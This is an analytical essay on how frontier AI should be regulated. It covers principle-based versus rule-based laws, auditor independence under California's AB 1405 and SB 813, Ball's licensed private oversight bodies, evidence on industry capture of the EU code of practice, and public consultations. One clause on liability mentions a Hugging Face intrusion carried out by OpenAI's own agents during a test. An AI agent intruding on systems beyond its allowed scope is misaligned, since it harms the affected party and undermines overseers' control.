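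American regulators first imposed detailed requirements on nuclear plants. These failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and critics also found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards regulating by broad principles. It had begun with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators begin with less expertise than AI companies.

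A simple model helps to separate how bad a disaster would be from how well each kind of law would prevent it. Let $k$ be the chance that the measure in a rule works, and assume every company obeys the rule because breaches are easy to prove. Under a principle, let $t$ be the chance that a company makes a serious effort, and $a$ the chance that such an effort produces a measure that works. The rule protects the public better when

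$$k > a\,t$$

Suppose officials have a 50% chance of prescribing the right measure in a rule, while a company that makes a serious effort to follow a principle has an 80% chance of finding one. The principle works 72% of the time if close oversight makes 90% of companies try, but 32% of the time if oversight is weak and only 40% try. With these numbers, the principle is better than the rule only when more than 62.5% of companies try.

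The size of the disaster multiplies the losses from both kinds of failure, so it cancels out of the formula. Grave risk is therefore a reason to choose whichever approach works more often and to spend more on oversight. It favours specific rules only if officials know what to prescribe or can't supervise companies well.

A law can also require a few measures that almost everyone thinks sensible and keep the general duty as well. If either part is enough to prevent the harm and the two fail independently, together they prevent it 86% of the time with close oversight and 66% with weak oversight. The gain would be smaller if companies treated the required measures as all they had to do. For model weights, where Schuett and colleagues place the duty near the middle of the spectrum, this combination still seems the best design.

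No office in California approves safety frameworks, so the state is closer to the weak-oversight case. The EU is closer to the original plan because the Commission can evaluate models itself.

### A public regulator with its own experts

Government employees could check compliance. Schuett and colleagues suggest that, before deploying a new frontier model, developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. They also think officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Over time, the regulator should be able to judge a safety case without outside help.

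The main advantage of public inspectors is that the company they inspect doesn't pay them and can't replace them. They can also compare what they see at different developers, and the law can give them the power to demand documents. But they are hard to hire, because developers pay much higher salaries than most research institutions and can offer unrestricted access to the models. A ministry that can't match these offers may hire inspectors who depend on the company to explain what they are looking at.

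Checking compliance would also cost money, though probably not much by the industry's standards. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites an agency estimate that enrolling private auditors and receiving complaints about them would have cost California $5 million to $10 million a year. A body that tested frontier models itself would presumably need much more.

### Auditors whom the company pays

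Private auditors can start sooner, and a government can let the companies pay for them, as Illinois does. But a company that chooses its auditor can replace it the next year, so the auditor has a reason to please the company.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million in profit from a client over the coming years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. An honest critical report would then cost the auditor $4 million on average. If there is a 10% chance that someone exposes a dishonest report, the penalty must exceed $40 million for honesty to be more profitable. Being struck off a register would cost an auditor with ten such clients $100 million, which is enough, but would cost an auditor with one such client only $10 million. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them may depend heavily on each one.

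California addressed part of this problem in AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, where a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor may not have a financial or other relationship with the client, apart from a reasonable fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with major responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but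 the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor must describe any gaps in the evidence or access it received and keep its records for at least ten years. Anyone, including the auditor's own staff, can report misconduct to the state. The state can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these requirements by following their profession's standards.

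AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to give their reports to anyone but the client, so a company could keep serious criticism private unless another law required publication. The bill's definition of a covered audit also probably excludes audits that check only whether a company kept its promises under the Accord, since those promises aren't state law.

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of the bill as premature, arguing that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. The objection has some force, since the final law tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But waiting for perfect standards would leave companies free to hire anyone, and a register at least lets the state see who is doing the audits.

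Under AB 1405, companies still choose their own auditors. A stronger remedy would be for a public body to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that a company couldn't drop an auditor for being strict. Another remedy would be direct reporting to the government, as in Anthropic's draft bill.

### Ball's licensed private bodies

Ball would go further and let private bodies do much of the regulator's job. He thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several bodies trying different methods would learn faster. His proposal works as follows:

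1. A statute lets the government authorise private oversight bodies, as many as it thinks fit.
2. The bodies compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance, under government oversight.
3. A frontier developer may opt in to oversight by one of these bodies, but doesn't have to.
4. The body checks whether the developer meets a higher standard of care and, if so, certifies it.
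5. The certified developer receives protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people it has wrongfully harmed, for its customers' misuse of its models.

Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to steal from a hospital. The hospital could sue an uncertified developer, arguing that better safeguards would have prevented the theft. If the developer were certified, the hospital couldn't recover its losses from the developer on that basis and would have to pursue the criminal. Certification gives the public more checking beforehand, but victims lose one possible source of compensation.

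The liability protection does not cover civil rights or consumer protection claims. It applies to misuse by customers, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's own agents acted during a test. Ball would let policymakers add harms such as algorithmic bias to the scheme, but would then also protect companies from liability for those harms.

Developers are more likely to join if they fear being sued. If oversight costs a developer $20 million a year and certification lowers its expected legal costs by $50 million, it should join. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, certification might save only $5 million, and the developer should stay out. The voluntary part of the scheme therefore attracts developers only if liability law is fairly strict.

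Developers that share safety information directly may violate antitrust law, so a private body would have an advantage over informal cooperation between companies. Ball suggests that a third party, public or private, could handle the exchange.

A weakness of Ball's proposal is that developers choose among private oversight bodies that compete for their business. Under pressure, such a body can go easy on a company, as an auditor can, but it can also write an easier standard. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards, with government overseeing the bodies. But the original problem remains, because a government needs its own experts to tell an efficient standard from a lax one. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote.

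### What survived in SB 813

California's SB 813 was at first close to Ball's proposal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI that had been certified by a private body designated by the Attorney General. A later draft, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write both minimum and more advanced safety standards.

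Newsom signed a much milder law on the same day as AB 1405. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the immunity nor the commission. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them. The organizations may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result, and they must report on their methods to the agency and the legislature every year.

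No company has to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. A good audit therefore gives a company some help in court, but far less than Ball proposed. This weaker protection is better for victims but gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

The law establishes evaluators but leaves the evaluations optional, so Senator McNerney's office overstates its effect in crediting it with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations". An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) more plausibly calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements. The timing is awkward, though, because the Accord's companies are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, about a year before California's January 2028 deadline for its criteria. Illinois's audit duty begins that same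 month, a year before California's register becomes compulsory.

### How to keep the law current

A law that starts with principles and becomes more specific needs a way to change without a long dispute each time, such as mandatory regular reviews. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as laws, technology and good practice change. But it sets no timetable, so a busy agency could leave the criteria alone for years. A fixed schedule would be better. SB 53 sets one for companies, which must review their own frameworks at least once a year.

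Legislators can also delegate the technical detail. In the EU, they can let the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts. European standards bodies also write harmonised standards, including ones on risk management, that companies can follow to meet the AI Act.

Legislators could require that model weights be secured against likely attackers, a regulator could name those attackers, and a standards body could specify the encryption. Adopting a new encryption method would then require no new statute. But a standards body that needs wide agreement can be slow, and companies may dominate it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as obeying the law.

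An expiry clause ends a law or licence on a set date unless someone renews it. The first draft of SB 813 would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). Each body would have had to show again that it deserved the role. The final law sets no fixed term and relies on the agency to notice a problem and act.

Expiry is riskier for a safety duty. If a duty to report incidents lapsed after three years, companies that disliked it would only have to stop the legislature from renewing it, which is usually easy in Congress. The three-year limit on pre-emption in the draft Frontier Act would have the opposite effect, because states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing.

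## How much influence do AI companies have over the rules that govern them?

AI companies strongly influence which dangers officials discuss and how they write the details of the rules. There is much less evidence that the companies have made regulation serve them at the public's expense. In the best-documented case, the drafting of the EU's code of practice, model developers had meetings with the drafters that other participants couldn't attend, and some of their requests appeared in the next draft. But the developers also failed to get many of the things they wanted, and it is hard to tell which changes the drafters would have made anyway.

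### Why regulators need the companies' knowledge

An official who writes a rule about testing models needs to know which tests still work, how long they take and whether models can recognise them. Most of the people who know this work for the developers. Dickinson thinks this makes AI especially prone to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise how little they know ask those companies for help, although the companies have a stake in what the rules say.

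This kind of capture can happen when a company withholds information, even if it never bribes or lies to the regulator. Suppose a company truthfully tells a regulator that a biology test is useless because every new model passes it, and the regulator drops the test from a draft rule. If the company knows of a better but slower test and doesn't mention it, the rule ends up weaker than it should be, and the regulator may never find out.

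Ball is less worried about this danger. He writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that would shut out competitors, although they have often used existing rules to their advantage. He also expects many other groups to lobby an AI regulator, including universities, lawyers, banks and media companies, because AI threatens their business. Ball treats this as a reason not to have a central regulator. But the same groups can lobby a legislature, and a regulator lobbied by several opposing interests may be harder for any one of them to control.

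### Telling capture from persuasion

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so it is not capture when a company improves a rule by persuading a regulator to drop a useless test, or when officials write a bad rule without industry influence.

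To show regulatory capture, someone would need evidence of what the public interest required, what the rule would have been without the companies' involvement, and how the companies changed it. A company's support for a rule is not enough, since the company may support it for good reasons.

Even the public interest is hard to define. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. They mentioned preventing harm in 15 of 17 interviews but agreed much less about goals such as fairness, innovation and transparency. Someone who cares most about discrimination may therefore see capture in a choice of priorities that someone who cares most about biological weapons finds sensible.

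Regulatory capture can make rules too strict or too weak. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies welcome heavy regulation because it keeps out newcomers. Most of the experts worried instead that AI companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

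### How companies reach policymakers

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table lists the six that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews | Examples |
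|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China; promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for a law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying computing power that universities can't afford |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data while publicising beneficial uses |
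| Status | 7 | Using the prestige of famous executives and of people who build models |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting events with news outlets |

The numbers show in how many interviews experts identified each channel as important. They don't measure how often a channel changes a rule. The researchers didn't choose their interviewees at random and contacted nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many were concerned about the industry's influence.

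Agenda-setting is probably the hardest form of influence to police, because companies can set the agenda by behaving well. Some interviewees feared that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments would set the terms for later regulation. They largely did, since California's SB 53 turned the companies' existing safety frameworks into a legal duty. Wei and colleagues add that such influence isn't always harmful. A legislature with no better model may reasonably start from what companies already do, but it needs to ask what they have left out.

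A study by the consumer group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These figures measure access but don't show what the companies gained from it.

Companies also hire people who know how the rules were made. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU AI Act. The experts disagreed about whether moves from government to industry were already a serious problem. Some expected them to become more common once governments had rules to enforce, because a former official who wrote a rule can tell a company how to interpret it.

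In a more recent and more critical study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles published around major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns and, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, found that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports are useful for finding out what companies try but much less useful for working out how often it succeeds, because journalists have more reason to write about a lobbying campaign that worked than one that officials ignored.

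### What companies put in writing

American agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, in which they publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and must consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies could exploit this by submitting so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. If AI companies do this, their comments should contain an unusual amount of evidence.

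*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the citations in comments submitted to 40 AI-related dockets, the public files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. It covers only dockets that led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. Removing comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from organised campaigns and files that couldn't be processed left 2,664 substantive comments out of an original 13,698. A language model extracted the citations. In a sample that people had marked by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of them, depending on the type of citation.

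Longer comments naturally contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. Leaving out its adjustments for particular organisations and dockets, their result amounts to

$$C = 4.01 \times r \times \left(\frac{w}{w_0}\right)^{1.261}$$

$C$ is the expected number of citations, $w$ is the number of words, and $w_0$ is the typical length. The ratio $r$ compares each group with businesses, for which $r = 1$.

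| Who wrote the comment | Ratio to businesses | Citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

For comments of equal length, those from government, universities, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. This counts against the idea that companies capture agencies through written comments alone, because other groups gave officials more evidence. Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence businesses supplied.

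This finding is a limited test of Wagner's worry about total volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. By the formula, a business comment twice the typical length would contain about 9.6 citations, as many as a university comment of typical length. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group. The analysis left out reports and articles attached to comments, which can also overwhelm an agency. Trade associations often speak for the same companies and cited far more than the companies did, especially laws and government documents. The business group isn't limited to frontier developers, whose comments could differ from the group's average.

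Businesses didn't stand out for citing their own work either. More than half of the 779 organisations and other commenters in that part of the study cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. Officials who want to guard against one-sided evidence should therefore check who produced it, whatever kind of organisation submitted it.

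The study doesn't cover lobbying or private meetings, where companies have the greatest advantage. A company that can explain its position to an official in person has less need to cite sources in a written comment. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has far more influence than other groups through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also couldn't test whether the comments had any effect, because many of the dockets never led to a regulation.

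### Do comments change rules?

The earlier research on other American regulations that Tran and colleagues review is mixed. The first studies, from around 1998 to 2002, found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through their comments. Later work with more data, much of it by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee, found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced groups, particularly businesses, influence the final rules more than others. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

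Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love suggests they do this to protect the rule in court, since it is harder to sue an agency for ignoring an objection it has visibly considered. An agency may therefore cite a company many times when explaining a rule that the company failed to change.

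None of this research is about frontier AI, and no federal agency has a general set of binding rules for it. New York may provide some of the first direct evidence once its Department of Financial Services starts writing regulations, because researchers can then compare each draft with the comments and the final text.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that EU legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left the duties for it rather vague. The EU's code of practice therefore had to settle much of what the law would require, which gave everyone involved a reason to fight over the wording.

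Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the result. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, whose work on frontier risks appears earlier, were among them. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

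The drafting went as follows:

1. On 30 September 2024 nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere attended an online opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).
2. In November the chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, with written comments due by the 28th. They received 354 responses.
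3. On 19 December they published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and asked for comments by 15 January.
4. On 11 March 2025 they published the third draft, and participants commented until the end of the month.
5. On 10 July the Commission published the final code, more than two months after the date set by the Act.

In each round, the AI Office also held separate workshops where model providers could talk to the chairs. It justified these by pointing out that the code was mainly addressed to providers.

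### Too much access or too little?

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the European Commission of giving technology companies privileged access. Their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relied on interviews with people involved and confidential lobby papers. They found that about 30 companies were on the list for the provider workshops, 15 of them American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

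Around 350 other organisations could take part only through the working groups and large plenary meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants said they could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings, only react with emojis. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

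According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". But the European Commission's own account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the provider workshops as an addition to the meetings open to everyone, so providers had a channel that others lacked.

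Some people thought providers had too little influence. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, wrote in an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that providers made up only about 4% of participants. They argued that the Act called for a more prominent role for providers, because under its wording providers "participate" in the process and others only "support" it. They also thought that the chairs were too academic, and that few companies might use a code that ignored technical realities. In January 2025, Google similarly complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

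Both complaints can be accurate, because providers can be heavily outnumbered overall and still each get more time with the people writing the text. Suppose a provider workshop and a working group meeting each last two hours. If 30 companies attend the workshop and 240 people attend the working group, each company gets an average of four minutes, eight times the 30 seconds available to each person in the working group.

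Providers also had a good claim to some separate time, since they would have to follow the code and knew which requirements were practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all, and the office included it while giving providers direct access. That is a fair defence of the workshops, but it doesn't explain why other groups didn't get one until the drafting was almost over.

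Both sides worried about the role of the outside consultants the Commission had hired to help with the process. Padova and Thess warned that it would be problematic if the consultants screened participants' submissions and drew conclusions from them. The campaigners' sources said that the consultants did review or summarise written submissions. All three consultancies had business ties to model providers. For example, the lead firm, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the AI Office. Those ties don't show that anyone distorted a summary. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners prepared a complaint about conflicts of interest for the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

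### What changed between the drafts

The third draft was milder than the second in several respects.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Copyright in datasets from others | Carry out due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
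| Models that reproduce protected work | Prohibit infringing uses | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |
| Performance indicators | Some examples, with more planned | None, but stronger reporting commitments |
| Commitments for models with systemic risk | 19 | 16 |

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that the third draft narrowed the role of outside evaluations. The first draft had included these as independent expert assessments and the second as external risk assessment.

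The changes are easiest to trace in the provision on discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, which providers had to identify and reduce, rather than as an additional risk, which carried weaker requirements. Microsoft and Google then used identical words to ask for it to become optional, in lobby papers they gave to EU member states. The third draft made it optional, so providers would have to look into it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's most advanced capabilities.

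The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this approach to fundamental rights made the code an outlier internationally, although the Act refers to international approaches that recognise harmful bias and discrimination. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups pointed out that if providers choose which optional risks to examine, outside assessors will look only at the risks the providers have chosen.

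### Did lobbying cause the change?

The sequence of events fits the campaigners' explanation. Two of the most powerful companies asked for a specific change, and it appeared in the next draft. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same text.

But the chairs may have had their own reasons for the change. CDT's criticism shows that the change rested on an interpretation of the Act under which systemic risks must come from a model's advanced capabilities, and a lawyer could reach that interpretation without Google's influence. One could also argue that a code for the most powerful models should focus on dangers that only those models pose and leave discrimination to other laws. The politics had shifted as well. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president attacked European regulation, and the responsible commissioner promised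 that the code would create no "extra burden".

A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the chairs would have done anyway. Suppose someone thinks at first that there is a 50% chance that the companies had enough influence to get this change, and that it was certain to happen if they did. Let $a$ be the chance that the chairs would have made it without them. After seeing the change, that person should put the chance that the companies had this influence at

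$$P = \frac{1}{1+a}$$

If there was a 50% chance that the chairs would have made the change anyway ($a$ = 0.5), the answer is 67%. If the chance was only 10% ($a$ = 0.1), it is 91%. The companies' papers alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

The campaigners' evidence is also selective, because they looked for places where the companies got what they wanted. A fair test would list everything each group asked for and count how often the drafters agreed, with some allowance for the merits of each request. Public documents give only parts of this list, but they include some company requests that failed. Hugging Face was on the list for the provider workshops, yet its comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, still objected to the selected types of systemic risk, as the company had done since the first draft. On the day the final code appeared, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called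 it a disproportionate burden, though a trade association has reason to complain even after a successful campaign.

Lobbying probably contributed to the change on discrimination, because the request was so specific and the companies had so much access. The present evidence is not enough to call this regulatory capture. That would also require showing that the public interest demanded a mandatory check for discrimination in this code, and the two sides disagree about whether it did.

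### The power to refuse

The code was voluntary and needed the companies' signatures, which also gave them influence that other groups could not have gained from more meeting time. Several large providers said they would not sign the second draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so officials had to concede enough to persuade them.

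In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the more serious allegation that in the final weeks the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and showed them the latest text when others couldn't see it. Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, may well have been in a position to know, but the article gives no dates or documents.

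They also suggested that the Commission could approve the code without the companies' signatures, or use its power to impose common rules instead. The more willing officials are to use these powers, the less a company gains by threatening not to sign. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 even after the code had become milder, which suggests that concessions don't reliably secure agreement.

### Safeguards

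Published records would make it much easier to judge cases like this one. Before the first provider workshop, the European Commission promised high-level minutes to all participants in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), but the campaigners' sources said they never received them. The workshops also took place under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so minutes might show that someone wanted discrimination made optional without showing that it was Google.

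Germany is more open about written lobbying. Its parliament's public lobby register contains *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper that criticizes the second draft as "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". Anyone can compare its requests with the next draft, whereas the campaigners had to get the Google and Microsoft papers from confidential sources. A regulator could publish every written request with the sender's name and black out only secrets, such as details that would help someone steal a model. One of Wei's interviewees expected disclosure of meetings to be only slightly effective, and most doubted that transparency would be enough by itself. But outsiders need transparency to know where to look for companies' influence.

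Drafters should also give a reason for each important change. The chairs wrote in the second draft that explaining their reasoning was a central priority. But the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the changes mainly as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying, which is too general to explain why assessing the risk of discrimination became optional. A useful explanation would set the old text beside the new, name the groups that asked for the change, and give the evidence or legal argument that persuaded the drafters. Love's findings are a warning that officials can write reasons mainly to protect themselves in court, so the explanations need to be specific enough to check.

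Fair access means everyone gets the same text on the same day, with enough time to respond. Participants had 27 days to comment on the second draft, but these included Christmas and New Year. Some had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. These conditions are much harder on a charity with one person following the process than on a company with a large policy team. The AI Office could keep the provider workshops and hold a matching one for other groups in every round, while the text can still change. Wei and colleagues add that the stage before a draft exists may be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. They accept that wider consultation can slow down policy in a field that moves quickly.

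Hiring technical staff would do the most to reduce a regulator's dependence on companies. Officials who can run a test themselves don't have to take a developer's word that it is useless or takes six months. But it matters who pays them. Companies have helped to fund technical advisers in Congress, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to support the strictest regulation. That may be because experts recognise unworkable ideas, or because they share the industry's assumptions. A regulator is more likely to find out which explanation is right if it pays its own specialists and limits how soon they can go to work for the companies they oversee.

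## How can the public and affected communities influence the rules?

People who don't work in AI policy can comment on draft rules, respond to government consultations or sit in a citizens' assembly. Officials usually still make the decision. These methods seem to work best when officials already have a specific proposal and must respond to what people say about it.

The people whom AI affects often know things that developers and regulators don't.

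| Group | What its members may know |
|---|---|
| Workers | Which safeguards people skip when a manager wants the job done faster |
| Users | How a model behaves in everyday use, long after the developer's tests |
| People subject to AI decisions | That a decision was wrong, and how hard it is to get it corrected |
| Creators | Whether a model reproduces their work |
| Open-source contributors | What people build with freely available models, and which duties a volunteer could never meet |
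| Residents near data centres | What the building does to local noise, water and electricity supplies |
| Employees of AI companies | Whether the company really ran the tests it describes in public |

Most methods of assessing AI's risks start from a checklist of known harms written by experts or AI companies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* that laypeople can fill gaps in these checklists, because they can describe how a harm arises in places experts rarely see. Laypeople also have views about who should fix it.

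Wide consultation adds much less on some technical questions, like whether a biology test can still distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, because the answer depends on laboratory evidence. But a rule about such tests also raises questions that biologists have no special authority to answer, such as how much risk is acceptable and whom a company must warn after an accident.

### Three consultations

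*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations that three governments held in 2023 and 2024. Australia asked about safe and responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a national plan for adopting AI ethically. The American consultation is closest to frontier AI because it covered powerful models whose weights anyone can download.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
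|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
| Time to reply | Nine weeks | Five weeks | Nine days |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Firms | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities and research groups | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profits | 65 | 17 | 3 |

The Colombian column isn't strictly comparable because Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor replying in a personal capacity would count as academia there but might count as an individual in the United States. Even so, the Colombian replies came mostly from people with academic or technical backgrounds.

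None of the governments tried very hard to reach the general public. The American agency announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia did more, with a discussion paper, an online town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for another 204. Its consultation also coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated tools to claim back welfare payments, and this timing may have made more people want to reply.

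Governments can show that they listened by explaining what they changed. An American official said the agency had "listened to concerns" but didn't say which ones, and its final report doesn't show how the comments affected it. Colombia told the researchers that its staff had worked relevant suggestions into the plan, but it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no changes marked. Australia took more than five months, then published a response that linked concerns to measures, including a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards.

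Aaronson and Moreno judge the three cases on a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation, a body for people who run such exercises.

| Level | What the government promises |
|---|---|
| Inform | To give people balanced and objective information |
| Consult | To listen, and to explain how the replies influenced the decision |
| Involve | To make sure the options it considers directly reflect people's concerns |
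| Collaborate | To develop the options with the public and follow its advice as far as possible |
| Empower | To carry out what the public decides |

Aaronson and Moreno add two smaller steps between consulting and involving: acknowledging the replies and responding to them. They conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none responded, because none really changed its policy. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which gave a detailed answer, and it may be generous to the other two, since the scale's definition of consulting includes explaining what the replies changed.

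### Is a low response rate a failure?

In each country, fewer than 1% of people replied, which Aaronson and Moreno treat as a sign of failure. But if 1% of Americans had replied, the agency would have received more than three million comments, far more than its staff could read carefully.

Who replies matters more than how many. Suppose one person in 50 has a particular problem with AI, and that anyone with the problem who answers a consultation will mention it. If $n$ people answer and a share $s$ of them have the problem, the chance that officials never hear about it is

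$$(1-s)^n$$

With 326 people chosen at random, $s$ is 0.02 and the chance that nobody mentions the problem is about 0.1%. With only 73 people, the chance rises to 23%. If people with the problem are ten times less likely to answer than everyone else, perhaps because they work long hours or have no internet access at home, $s$ falls to about 0.002 and the chance is about 50% even with 326 replies.

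A few hundred replies can be enough to find the common problems, if they come from people affected by AI systems. Officials could learn more from a modest effort to reach welfare claimants or warehouse workers than from a large advertising campaign that mostly attracts replies from people who already follow AI policy.

### What happens to comments on draft rules

The public's record of influencing rules looks better when an American agency publishes a proposed rule. For *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, on every kind of regulation. They grouped near-identical comments so that mass campaigns wouldn't dominate, and used language models to match claims in the comments to particular provisions of the rules.

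About 30% of the comments were technical, for example because they cited a statute or discussed a specific provision. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals were technical. Commenters concentrated on certain provisions, which suggests they had read the proposal and weren't just reacting to its subject.

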